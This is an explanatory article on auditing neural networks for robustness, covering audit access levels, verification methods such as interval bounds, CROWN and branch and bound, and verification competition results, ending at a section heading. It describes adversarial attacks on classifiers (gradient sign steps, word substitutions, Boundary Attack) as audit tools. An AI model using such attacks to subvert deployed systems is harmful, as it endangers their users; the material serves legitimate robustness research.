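# White-box auditing and robustness certification: what needs a model's weights, and what can be shown without them

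## What a robustness audit claims and what access it needs

In a robustness audit, an evaluator checks whether small changes to an input can change an AI model's answer. The evaluator can search for a change that flips the answer, estimate how often random changes flip it, or try to prove that no change within a stated limit can flip it. Research on such proofs is called robustness certification, and it borrows from the older practice of proving computer programs correct. Most of its methods use the model's weights, which outside evaluators seldom have. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party assessment of the leading AI companies, describes query-only access as typical of most current third-party evaluations. An auditor therefore has to know which findings depend on the weights and exactly what each finding means.

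### A network as a function with weights

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, a textbook for beginners, starts with a very small one:

$$f(x) = \max(0,\ 2x + 1)$$

The first step multiplies the input by 2 and adds 1. The second step, called a rectified linear unit (ReLU), replaces a negative result with zero. The constants 2 and 1 are the network's weights (the added constant is also called a bias), and training adjusts them. Larger networks arrange many such steps in layers, where each layer works on the previous layer's results. These intermediate results, called activations, change with every input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends.

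An image classifier takes pixel values as input, and its last layer produces a score for each class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. A language model works the same way, except that it first turns each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers (an embedding), and its scores rank the possible next pieces of text.

A gradient is the list of rates at which an output changes as each input number changes. In the small network above, at $x = 3$, raising $x$ by 0.1 raises the output by 0.2, so the gradient is 2. At $x = -3$, the ReLU outputs zero and a small change to $x$ leaves the output unchanged, so the gradient is 0. Anyone who has the weights can compute all these rates at once by working backwards through the layers. Someone who uses the model through an API (application programming interface) cannot do this, because the API sends the input to the developer's computers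 and returns an answer, sometimes with probabilities, without exposing the weights, activations or gradients.

### Robustness as a claim about a set of inputs

*A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) quotes a 2022 draft of ISO/IEC 25059, a quality standard for AI systems, which defines robustness broadly as the degree to which a system can "maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". Nobody could prove that a system meets this definition, because it puts no limit on the circumstances. Certification starts from a narrower claim about one input $x$ and an explicit set $S(x)$ of altered versions of it, called the perturbation set.

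Write $f_j(x')$ for the score that the network gives class $j$ on an altered input $x'$, and let $c$ be the class it predicts for the original. The margin is

$$m(x') = f_c(x') - \max_{j \neq c} f_j(x')$$

If "panda" scores 6.1 and the runner-up, "gibbon", scores 4.0, the margin is 2.1. The prediction holds as long as the margin stays above zero, so the network is robust at $x$ if $m(x') > 0$ for every $x'$ in $S(x)$. To verify this, it is enough to show that the smallest margin in the set, or a lower bound on it, is positive. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certification methods, sets up the problem in this way but takes $c$ to be the true class, so a certificate in its sense also shows that the answer is right. With $c$ as the predicted class, a certificate shows only that the answer, which may be wrong, stays the same.

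*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) reproduces the usual image example, a photograph of a panda that a classifier labels "gibbon" after someone adds noise too faint for a person to see. A suitable perturbation set here contains every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than some small amount $\epsilon$. This set is far too large to check image by image. Even if each of 10,000 pixels could only keep its value or change by one step up or down, there would be $3^{10{,}000}$ images, a number with 4,772 digits. The paper also shows a stop sign with a few stickers on it, another kind of change that has fooled classifiers. Stickers alter a few pixels by a lot, so a certificate against faint noise does not cover them.

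*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) tests models that classify film reviews as positive or negative. Its perturbation set allows replacing any combination of words in a review with similar ones, such as "made" with "delivered", "best" with "better" and "films" with "movies". The median review has $10^{31}$ altered versions, and the largest number for any review is $10^{271}$. When the substitutions were chosen adversarially, a normally trained model classified only 8% of reviews correctly. Adding altered reviews to the training data raised this accuracy to 35%, and training the model so that its worst case could be bounded raised it to 75%.

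Ordinary testing falls short in both examples because the claim covers inputs that are in nobody's data set. *SAFER* (2020), another paper on word substitution, states that without extra information about the model's structure, one has to examine every candidate sentence, and the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of words an attacker may replace. The weights provide that information. Jia and colleagues used them for bound propagation, which carries a range of possible values through the network layer by layer, so they never had to list the $10^{31}$ reviews.

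### Every input in the set, or most inputs from a distribution

A weaker claim sounds almost the same. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) contrasts the demand that no perturbation changes the answer with the demand that most do not. In symbols, the strong claim is

$$f \text{ predicts } c \text{ on } x' \text{ for every } x' \in S(x)$$

and the weak one is

$$\Pr_{x' \sim D}\,[\,f \text{ predicts } c \text{ on } x'\,] \geq 1 - \rho$$

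Unlike the strong claim, the weak claim depends on a probability distribution $D$ over the altered inputs and a tolerated failure rate $\rho$. Changing $D$ changes the claim, even if the set of altered inputs stays the same.

A toy classifier shows how much random testing can miss. Suppose it sorts 10,000-pixel images into two classes, and its margin is a weighted sum of the pixels in which every weight is $+1$ or $-1$. On a given image the margin is 10, and each pixel can change by at most 0.01. If the changes are random, independent and uniform over that range, they mostly cancel, and the margin typically shifts by about 0.6. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random terms, the chance that the margin drops by 10 or more is below $10^{-21}$. A billion random trials would almost certainly find no failure. But someone who knows the signs of the weights can move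 every pixel by 0.01 in the harmful direction, which lowers the margin by 100, to $-90$.

For this classifier, the signs of the weights are the signs of the gradient. The fast gradient sign method, one of the earliest attacks on neural networks, applies the same idea to real networks. It computes the gradient of the model's error and moves each pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the error. The toy classifier therefore satisfies the weak claim, because its failure rate is too low to measure, but a single computation shows that it doesn't satisfy the strong one.

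Which claim an audit should make depends on where the altered inputs come from, and researchers disagree about the default. Zhang et al. (2022), in *PRoA*, consider worst-case verification unduly pessimistic for many realistic applications and prefer to bound the chance of failure. Anderson and colleagues hold that a system which works most of the time is not good enough. Both positions seem right for their own cases. A bound on the chance of failure suits rain on a camera lens, which falls at random, while worst-case verification suits malware detection, where an attacker searches for an input that the detector misses. Some kinds of noise rule out a worst-case guarantee. Gaussian noise, for example, has no upper limit, so every image is possible in principle, and any classifier that ever gives two different answers will fail on some of them. *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random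 Input Noise from Samples* (2020) accordingly treats the worst-case requirement as often too strict for random inputs.

Some certificates rest on random sampling and carry a small chance of being wrong. Li and colleagues call such methods probabilistic verification. If a failure exists anywhere in the set, the method must have a high probability, say 99.9%, of refusing to certify. That 99.9% describes the reliability of the procedure. The certificate still makes a claim about every input in the set, which is much stronger than a finding that 99.9% of altered inputs keep their answer.

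### What each level of access permits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) applies the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box, already used in security and software testing, to audits of AI systems. It also introduces two more terms, de facto white-box and outside-the-box access. Black-box access lets an auditor send inputs of their own design and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as embeddings, certain activations or output probabilities. White-box access gives the auditor full access to weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on data the auditor chooses. De facto white-box access falls between grey-box and white-box access. The auditor can run any computation on the model's internals but cannot copy the weights. Outside-the-box access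 is a separate category that covers documents, training data, source code and the results of internal tests, and does not on its own allow the auditor to query the model.

Casper and colleagues list the techniques that each level allows. Rearranged by what the auditor has to reach, their list looks like this:

| What the auditor can use | Techniques | Least access that suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Test sets; attacks devised by hand; transfer-based attacks, which start on another model whose weights are known; gradient-free attacks | Black-box |
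| Output probabilities | Attacks that follow the probabilities | Grey-box |
| Gradients | Gradient-based attacks; hybrid attacks, which combine methods | De facto white-box |
| Weights and activations | Latent space attacks, which alter the activations instead of the input; mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computation inside the model | De facto white-box |
| Fine-tuning | Further training that brings out dormant abilities | De facto white-box |
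| No restrictions | Copying the weights | White-box |
| Documents, data and code | Evaluations of the development method and the data; tests that complement the developer's own; use of the source code | Outside-the-box |

Full white-box access differs from de facto white-box access only in letting auditors copy the weights, which an audit rarely requires. The table has no row for certification, but we can infer its place from what the methods compute. Bound propagation uses the weights of every layer, so it belongs beside the latent space attacks and should be possible under de facto white-box access. Certificates based on sampling need only queries.

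Papers use these labels differently, especially "grey-box". Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues' list reserves fine-tuning for the two higher levels. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating AI systems after an incident, grey-box access means having server logs, system prompts and records of tool use, but none of the model's internals. An audit report can avoid this ambiguity by listing what the auditor could query, read and modify.

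### Access and kind of finding are separate questions

It is tempting to assume that weights yield proofs and queries yield estimates. The grid below has a method in every cell.

| | Certificate | Search for failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weights** | Bound propagation | Gradient-based attack | Probability bound computed from the weights (PROVEN) |
| **Queries** | Randomized smoothing, for a modified classifier | Boundary Attack | Random sampling |

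The top row shows three uses of the same weights. Bound propagation gives a proof about the whole perturbation set. A gradient-based attack finds, at best, one input on which the model fails. *PROVEN* (2018) converts the bounds that worst-case verifiers already compute from the weights into a bound on how likely random noise is to change the prediction. White-box access alone does not make a finding a certificate. An auditor who uses the weights only to run attacks proves nothing about the inputs that the attacks did not reach.

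The methods in the bottom row don't need access to the model's internals. Boundary Attack starts from an image of a different class and moves it step by step towards the original, staying on the wrong side of the border between the two classes, until the difference is hard to see. Random sampling draws altered inputs from a distribution and counts failures, and Zhang et al. show that the count can bound the failure rate of a black-box network with stated confidence. Unlike the other two, randomized smoothing uses queries alone to support a claim about every input in a set. However, its certificate applies only to a new classifier that returns the majority answer over many noisy copies of the input, not to the original model behind the API.

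Readers of audits most often misread the middle column. If a search finds one altered image that makes the model classify the panda as a gibbon, that image refutes the claim of robustness, however the auditor found it, and anyone with access to the same model can confirm it with a query. A failed search does not show that the model has no failures, because the method may have been too weak to find them. Anderson and colleagues, for example, describe models that developers trained to withstand the fast gradient sign method. The models withstood it and other single-step attacks, but attacks that take several smaller steps, recomputing the gradient each time, still broke them.

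A failed proof is also inconclusive, at least for the many verifiers that compute only a lower bound on the margin, because the bound may be too loose to prove robustness even when the model is robust. Li and colleagues therefore describe attacks as overestimating robustness and verifiers as underestimating it. Suppose a model classifies 100 test images correctly, an attack breaks 20 of them, and a verifier certifies 60. The model is then robust on between 60 and 80 of the images. The 20 that were neither broken nor certified remain undecided until someone finds a better attack or a tighter proof.

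## Certifying a network from its weights

A verifier is a program that tries to prove a robustness claim. The auditor specifies the network, the input and the perturbation set. The verifier bounds each layer's possible outputs over that set and uses those bounds to derive a lower bound on the margin. If the lower bound is positive, the proof is complete. If it is negative, the verifier tightens the bound and searches for an altered input that changes the network's answer.

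A network with two ReLUs is small enough to take through all of this by hand. It reads two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and scores two classes, A and B:

$$f_A = \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2), \qquad f_B = \max(0,\ x_1 - x_2)$$

At the input $(1, 0.5)$ the scores are $f_A = 1.5$ and $f_B = 0.5$, so the network predicts A with a margin $m = f_A - f_B$ of 1. Each coordinate may move by up to $e$ in either direction, so the perturbation set is a square around the input. Certifying the prediction means showing that $m$ stays positive over the whole square.

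### Fixing the claim

The verifier reads the weights from a file, usually in ONNX, a standard format that stores a network's layers and weights. A second file specifies the claim by describing a counterexample to it. For $e = 0.3$, it would list the input ranges $0.7 \leq x_1 \leq 1.3$ and $0.2 \leq x_2 \leq 0.8$, and the output that counts as a failure, $f_B \geq f_A$. The verifier returns "sat" if it finds a counterexample and "unsat" if it proves that none exists. Either result applies to the network in the file, which may differ from the one users reach.

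In the example, the first layer has the weights $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, and the margin has the weights $(1, -1)$ on the two scores. With ten classes, the verifier would have to bound nine margins, one for each rival class. It gets each margin's weights by subtracting the rival's row of last-layer weights from the predicted class's row.

### Bounding with intervals

Interval bound propagation is the cheapest way to bound a layer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give the rule for a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$ and adds $b$. Let $W^+$ keep the positive weights and $W^-$ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. If the inputs lie between $l$ and $u$, the outputs lie between

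$$W^+ l + W^- u + b \quad \text{and} \quad W^+ u + W^- l + b$$

The rule finds the smallest possible output by multiplying each positive weight by the low end of its input's range and each negative weight by the high end, then adding the products. This requires knowing the signs of the weights to choose the right ends, and their sizes to calculate the sum.

At $e = 0.3$, the sum $x_1 + x_2$ lies between 0.9 and 2.1, and the difference $x_1 - x_2$ lies between $-0.1$ and 1.1. The ReLUs leave the first range unchanged and raise the lower end of the second to 0. The margin is then at least $0.9 - 1.1 = -0.2$, so this bound doesn't prove that the margin stays positive.

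This bound is too low because it combines two extremes that cannot occur together. The score $f_A$ falls to 0.9 only when $x_1 = 0.7$, and $f_B$ rises to 1.1 only when $x_1 = 1.3$. The calculation replaces the two scores with separate ranges, which discards the fact that both depend on the same $x_1$. For any $e$ up to 0.75, the interval bound is $1 - 4e$, so intervals certify the prediction only when $e$ is below 0.25.

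The looseness compounds with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split a verifier's work across two graphics processors (GPUs), which required them to use intervals for some intermediate ranges. On a network with two layers of 256 neurons, the final bounds matched those of the unsplit verifier almost exactly. The lower bound was too low by 5.6 with four layers and by 792 with six. The true values still lay within all of these bounds, but a lower bound as loose as the last one will rarely certify anything.

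### Bounding with lines

Linear relaxation avoids the lost dependence by keeping $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the formula until the end. Multiplying by weights is already linear, so only the ReLUs need to be approximated, and often not all of them. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) states the distinction these methods depend on. A ReLU is stable if its input stays on one side of zero over the whole perturbation set, and it then acts as a linear function. If the input can cross zero, no single line describes the ReLU, so the verifier has to approximate it.

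At $e = 0.3$ the first ReLU is stable, so $f_A = x_1 + x_2$ exactly. The second can receive anything from $-0.1$ to 1.1 and is unstable. CROWN, the best-known method of this kind, encloses an unstable ReLU between two lines. If its input $z$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, then

$$\lambda z \ \leq\ \max(0, z)\ \leq\ \frac{u}{u - l}(z - l), \qquad 0 \leq \lambda \leq 1$$

The upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the range. Because $f_B$ enters the margin with the weight $-1$, a lower bound on the margin needs the upper line. Here that line is $f_B \leq \tfrac{11}{12}(x_1 - x_2 + 0.1)$, which gives

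$$m \ \geq\ (x_1 + x_2) - \tfrac{11}{12}(x_1 - x_2 + 0.1) \ =\ \tfrac{1}{12}x_1 + \tfrac{23}{12}x_2 - \tfrac{11}{120}$$

The $x_1$ terms have almost cancelled. Both remaining coefficients are positive, so the right-hand side is smallest at the corner $(0.7, 0.2)$, where it equals 0.35. This positive bound certifies the prediction at $e = 0.3$, where intervals failed. For $e$ between 0.25 and 0.75 the bound is $1.25 - 3e$, which is positive up to about $e = 0.417$.

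In a deep network, CROWN works backwards from the margin to the input, multiplying each layer's weight matrix by the slopes of the lines chosen there. The final coefficients, like $\tfrac{1}{12}$ and $\tfrac{23}{12}$ above, are therefore products of weights from every layer. A later version, α-CROWN, uses gradient ascent to find the lower slopes $\lambda$ that give the highest bound. It would not help in the example, because the only unstable ReLU enters through its upper line, whose slope is fixed.

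### Splitting into cases

The relaxation gives a lower bound of 0.35, but the true minimum is 0.4. Branch and bound finds the true minimum by splitting the problem into two cases at the unstable ReLU. When $x_1 - x_2 \geq 0$, the second ReLU outputs its input, so $m = (x_1 + x_2) - (x_1 - x_2) = 2x_2$, which is at least 0.4. When $x_1 - x_2 \leq 0$, the ReLU outputs zero, so $m = x_1 + x_2$, which is at least 0.9. The smaller bound, 0.4, holds for the whole square, and no better bound exists because $m$ equals 0.4 at $(1, 0.2)$. In general the minimum is $1 - 2e$, so the prediction holds for every $e$ below 0.5.

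The bound of 0.9 in the second case comes from the corner $(0.7, 0.2)$, which violates the case's condition that $x_1 \leq x_2$. β-CROWN uses this condition to tighten the bound. Because $x_1 - x_2$ is never positive here, adding $\beta(x_1 - x_2)$ with $\beta \geq 0$ never raises the expression, so the minimum of $x_1 + x_2 + \beta(x_1 - x_2)$ is still a valid lower bound. With $\beta = 1$ the expression becomes $2x_1$, and the bound rises from 0.9 to 1.4. The tighter bound doesn't change the result in this small example, but in a large search it lets the verifier close a case earlier instead of splitting it again. Vorobyov and Ilyushin also point out that a GPU can compute bounds for thousands of cases in parallel.

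Exact solvers start from the other end and describe the network completely before they simplify anything. For the unstable ReLU with input $z$, a mixed-integer program introduces a variable $a$ that must be 0 or 1, and the constraints

$$f_B \geq 0, \quad f_B \geq z, \quad f_B \leq u\,a, \quad f_B \leq z - l(1 - a)$$

The constraints force $f_B = z$ when $a = 1$ and $f_B = 0$ when $a = 0$. The network's weights appear in the program as coefficients, and they also affect $l$ and $u$, which come from an earlier bounding step. A general-purpose optimizer then minimizes the margin. If it lets $a$ take fractional values, the constraints' upper bound on $f_B$ is exactly CROWN's upper line, so the two approaches are closely related. Other exact tools borrow techniques from solvers for logic problems. NeuralSAT, for instance, records combinations of ReLU states that cannot occur together and skips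 every later case that contains one.

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false claim, and complete if, given enough time, it proves every true claim and refutes every false one. Interval methods and linear relaxation are sound but not complete. Branch and bound is both, at least for ReLU networks in exact arithmetic.

### Searching for a counterexample

A false claim cannot be proved, so verifiers also run attacks. At $(1, 0.5)$ both ReLUs are active and the margin equals $2x_2$, so its gradient is $(0, 2)$ and decreasing $x_2$ lowers the margin fastest. At $e = 0.6$ this leads to $(1, -0.1)$, where A scores 0.9 and B scores 1.1. The answer has changed, so the prediction is not robust at this distance. At $e = 0.3$ the same attack leads to $(1, 0.2)$, where the margin is 0.4. This equals the proven lower bound, so 0.4 is the exact minimum margin at this distance.

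In large networks the gradient changes from one region to the next, so a single step rarely finds the worst point. The usual method is projected gradient descent, which uses the weights only to compute the gradient. It takes many small steps and moves the input back into the perturbation set whenever it leaves.

### Lipschitz bounds

Another kind of certificate uses a Lipschitz constant $L$ for the margin. If no input coordinate moves by more than $e$, the margin changes by at most $L e$, so an input with margin $m$ is safe for every $e$ below $m / L$. The same $L$ works for all inputs, whereas the bounds in the earlier steps must be recomputed for each one.

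The simplest estimate of $L$ multiplies one constant per layer. In the first layer of the example, the absolute weights in each row add up to 2. A ReLU never enlarges a difference, so it contributes a factor of 1. The absolute weights of the margin also add up to 2. The product is 4, which gives $1 - 4e$, the same as the interval bound in this example. The true constant is 2, because the absolute entries of the margin's gradient, which is $(0, 2)$ or $(1, 1)$ in some regions of the plane, never add up to more than 2. With that constant the certificate would extend to 0.5, but finding it requires analyzing the layers together. The product can grow very fast, reaching 4,096 for twelve layers with a constant of 2 each.

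*BlockCert* (2025) runs into this problem with language models. It replaces blocks of a model with extracted versions and asks how far the final outputs can drift apart. If block $i$ introduces an error of at most $\varepsilon_i$, the bound on the total is

$$\sum_i \varepsilon_i \prod_{j > i} L_j$$

so every later block can magnify an early error. The paper obtains certified local constants for a few sublayers of TinyLlama, a small open language model. For the rest it assumes that the Lipschitz property holds, and it measures the errors on sample text. It explicitly makes no claim about all possible inputs of a real language model.

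### When a method fails to certify

We can now compare the methods on the same input. The last column gives the certified radius, the largest distance that a method can certify.

| Method | Lower bound at $e = 0.2$ | At $e = 0.3$ | At $e = 0.45$ | Certifies every $e$ below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.8 | 0.25 |
| Lipschitz bound, layer by layer | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.8 | 0.25 |
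| Linear relaxation | 0.6 | 0.35 | −0.1 | about 0.417 |
| Splitting on the second ReLU | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

At $e = 0.45$ only splitting certifies the prediction, although the network's robustness does not depend on the method used. A prediction can therefore be robust even when a method fails to certify it. A certified radius of 0.25 from intervals depends on both the network and the method, so readers of an audit need to know which method was used to interpret the number.

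### How verifiers perform in competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. The 2025 edition had 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks, each a set of related problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Every tool received the networks as ONNX files and ran on cloud hardware of equal cost. A correct proof or valid counterexample earned 10 points, a wrong answer lost 150, and a timeout scored zero. The large penalty seems sensible because users need to be able to trust a verifier's results.

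The winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines optimized linear relaxation with branch and bound on a GPU and adds mixed-integer programming for small networks. It solved 2,575 of the 2,699 regular problems, or 95%. Of those answers, 1,493 were proofs and 1,082 were counterexamples. The average is flattering, because 1,080 of the problems came from a single benchmark with very small networks. Broken down, the results vary a good deal:

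| Benchmark | Task | Parameters per network | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | Classifying sentences from embeddings | 4,000 | 100% of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | Avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 100% of 186 |
| ViT | Classifying images with small transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 62.5% of 200 |
| CORA | Classifying images | 575,000–1.1 million | 85% of 180 |
| CIFAR-100 | Classifying images | 2.5–3.8 million | 64.5% of 200 |
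| TinyImageNet | Classifying images | 3.6 million | 87.5% of 200 |
| VGGNet-16 | Classifying images | 138 million | 100% of 18 |

The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks exclude easy images, which plain CROWN could verify, so a rate of 64.5% on CIFAR-100 applies only to the harder images that remain.

The 2026 edition grew to 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks. α,β-CROWN again came first, solving 3,164 of 3,373 regular problems (94%), according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The drop of one percentage point means little, because the regular track now includes benchmarks that had been in the extended track or did not exist. Vibecheck came second, solving 3,108. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it over two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, mostly running the model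 Opus 4.8.

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant, gives some idea of how much refinement contributes. It runs projected gradient descent, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and does no splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far behind α,β-CROWN's 1,182, but only 544 proofs, compared with α,β-CROWN's 1,982. SuperSimple ran on a machine without a GPU, so part of the difference is due to hardware. Still, the pattern is what we would expect from the two-neuron example, since bounds good enough to prove the easy cases leave many true claims unproven.

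### Soundness in practice

A verifier whose method is sound in theory can still have bugs in its code. The α,β-CROWN team designed SoundnessBench, a benchmark to expose such bugs. In its 2025 version, every problem had a hidden counterexample that standard attacks were unlikely to find, so any reported proof was almost certainly wrong. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, while NeuralSAT reported 12 proofs and another verifier, CORA, reported 18. The competition's main scoring awarded points for these proofs. Under a second scoring with a small numerical tolerance, the count of wrong answers for NeuralSAT and CORA rose by exactly the number of proofs each had reported.

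Another result from 2025 shows how a statistical finding can be mistaken for a proof. On CIFAR-100, NNV reported 190 of the 200 problems as verified and took first place on that benchmark. α,β-CROWN had found counterexamples to 29 of the 200, so at least 19 of NNV's results must be false. NNV's developers state that one of its methods, meant for larger networks, offers only probabilistic guarantees. That method probably produced these answers. SobolBox, which treats the network as a black box and samples its outputs, reported 795 of the safeNLP problems as safe. α,β-CROWN proved 433 safe and found counterexamples to all the others, so at least 362 of SobolBox's results must be false. Its developer describes its "unsat" (safe) answers as high-confidence but unsound, but a reader who saw only the word "unsat" would not know this.

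In 2026 the competition's organizers counted one wrong answer or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN, 58 for nnenum, 94 for NeuralSAT and 955 for Agate, a new tool whose author blames a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. Vibecheck and several other verifiers had none. An auditor can reduce the risk of relying on a wrong answer by running two independently written verifiers and testing both on problems with known answers. A more thorough remedy is for the verifier to output a proof that a small, separate program can check. The competition does not yet require such proofs, but Ladner and colleagues describe this as a long-term goal for it.

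Rounding can cause errors even in a program without bugs, because the mathematics above assumes exact numbers and computers round after each operation. In the example at $e = 0.4999999$, the true minimum of the margin is 0.0000002. Single-precision rounding errors are about that size for numbers near 1, so the computed margin might be zero or negative even though the proof is valid. Kaulen and colleagues found the same problem in 2025, when some counterexamples changed the network's answer on one machine but not on another.

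For 2026 the organizers required every counterexample to lie exactly inside the stated perturbation set. If the output then missed the failure condition by no more than $10^{-4}$, the tool kept its points, but the counterexample could not overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that no such rule can settle borderline cases independently of the software and hardware. A verifier can guard against rounding error by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. PyRAT's developers, whose tool came third, claim that it is sound under floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor. An auditor can take a simpler precaution and accept a certificate only when the lower bound on the margin clearly exceeds any plausible rounding error.

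### The scale that verification has reached

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to certify. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems for VGGNet-16, which has 138 million parameters, but only 62.5% of the problems for transformers about two thousand times smaller. Some of the VGGNet-16 problems alter only one pixel, and a small perturbation set leaves most ReLUs stable. Networks in the cGAN benchmark have up to 68 million parameters, and some include transformer components, but only five input numbers vary. α,β-CROWN solved all 21 cGAN problems in 2025.

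Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, are hard to verify for another reason. They multiply activations by one another and pass the results through functions that are curved everywhere, so the verifier has to approximate at every such step, not only at unstable ReLUs. The two transformers in the ViT benchmark have two and three layers and classify about 60% of unaltered images correctly. Their designers deliberately made them shallow and narrow and replaced layer normalization, a standard component, with one that is easier to verify. Even so, the best verifier in 2025 left 75 of the 200 problems unsolved, with each pixel allowed to change by at most one brightness step out of 255.

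Outside the competition, *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends certification to BERT-tiny, with 4.4 million parameters, and GPT-2, with 124 million. The paper bounds the behaviour of attention heads over a neighbourhood of the input, which is a narrower claim than a bound on the model's answer. Attention heads determine which other words a model draws on when it processes a word. One step of the attention calculation is exact for BERT-tiny, but the method needs an extra term for GPT-2, which normalizes its activations before that step. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is much smaller than the language models that companies now sell. These results give no reason to think that an auditor could now certify the answers of such a commercial model from its weights, even with full access.

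Memory is another obstacle. A single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons needs about 4 gigabytes for its weights, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured a peak of nearly 27 gigabytes when they ran CROWN on a network with one such layer. Dividing both the weights and CROWN's coefficient matrices between two GPUs halved the peak, but it produced the looser bounds described earlier for deeper networks. Dividing only the stored weights reduced the peak by 34–39% and left the bounds identical to the last bit. They also found that during branch and bound, the adjustable slopes, which are separate for each neuron, take up more memory than the weights. More hardware will therefore help with memory, but it won't tighten loose bounds.

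### Worst-case cost

Complete verification can take exponential time. With $k$ unstable ReLUs there are up to $2^k$ cases to check, so 50 of them can produce more than $10^{15}$ cases. Vorobyov and Ilyushin cite a proof that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, which comes from the paper that introduced the solver Reluplex. No known method solves every NP-complete problem quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

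The SAT ReLU benchmark encodes logical formulas as networks with one input per variable, so that a counterexample exists exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every such formula quickly. Yet α,β-CROWN and two other tools solved all 100 of the benchmark's problems in 2025, with formulas of up to 100 variables. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, NP-completeness rules out a guarantee of speed on every network, but it doesn't determine how long a particular network will take.

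How long certification takes can depend on details that don't affect the network's behaviour. ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more unstable ReLUs. On a benchmark that mixes these rewritten networks with their originals, α,β-CROWN solved 77.7% of the problems in 2025 and the runner-up solved 35%. A developer could in principle use this method to make a network harder to audit without changing its outputs. Even when no one intends this, a timeout may reflect how the network is written, which is one more reason not to treat it as evidence of fragility.

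### Networks not trained for certification

Bounds are usually loosest on networks trained only for accuracy. The common remedy is certified training, which includes the verifier's bound in the training objective so that the resulting network is easier to bound. Jia and colleagues trained their film-review classifier this way. Albarghouthi describes theoretical results showing that, for a given network, another network computes nearly the same function and can be verified using intervals alone. However, the known construction is probably exponential in size.

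Certified training usually lowers accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report figures for six image classifiers trained with a recent method. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, a network trained for changes of up to 2/255 per pixel classified 83.5% of unaltered images correctly, and α,β-CROWN certified 66.0%. A wider version classified 85.4% correctly, but the certified share fell to 60.3%, and 14.3% of the images were still undecided after 1,000 seconds each. With the larger limit of 8/255, the first design classified 57.2% correctly, and 35.5% were certified. Few developers would give up that much accuracy for a certificate unless a regulator or customer demanded one.

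The competition's CIFAR-100 benchmark uses networks trained with CROWN's bounds, and one of the two small transformers had interval bounds in its training objective. An auditor who receives an ordinary network should therefore expect lower rates than those in the table. Certified training can't help that auditor, because the retrained model would not be the one under audit. The remaining options are more splitting, a smaller perturbation set, or a different kind of certificate such as randomized smoothing, which does not need bounds on the layers.

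### Realistic changes to the input

Sets defined by a distance, such as the square around $(1, 0.5)$, are easy to calculate with, but they leave out many changes that matter to users, such as the stickers on the stop sign or a different writer's wording.

Verification researchers respond by modelling realistic changes and verifying the network on the changes the model can produce. One VNN-COMP benchmark joins a generative network to a classifier of handwritten digits. The generative network takes a digit and a few numbers that control its slant, so a small range of those numbers represents a family of slanted digits. α,β-CROWN solved all 72 problems in 2025 and proved 65 of them. The proofs cover the slants that the generative network can draw, which may differ from the slants in people's handwriting. MetaRoom applies a similar idea to a robot's camera, computing how each pixel changes as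 the camera moves. The verifiers do well on it, but the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre along one axis.

For text, the safeNLP benchmark starts from sentences in which a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, or asks for medical advice. Its designers generate variants of each sentence with typing errors, changed words and full paraphrases, turn them all into embeddings with a fixed language model, and take the smallest box that contains them. The verifier must then prove that a small classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box. A paraphrase that nobody generated may fall outside the box, and much of the box may correspond to no sentence at all. In this benchmark, α,β-CROWN certified only the classifier, a filter with 128 hidden neurons, and not the language model that computes the embeddings.

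Sets built from real variants can still be more informative than sets defined by a plain distance. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* compared the two on BERT-tiny, using groups of five paraphrases. Two attention heads had the same uninformative bounds under a uniform ball of radius 0.002, but could be distinguished using the sets built from paraphrases. No verifier can check whether the chosen set represents the inputs the system will receive, so an auditor has to defend the choice separately, with evidence about those inputs.

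## What stops working when the model is behind an API

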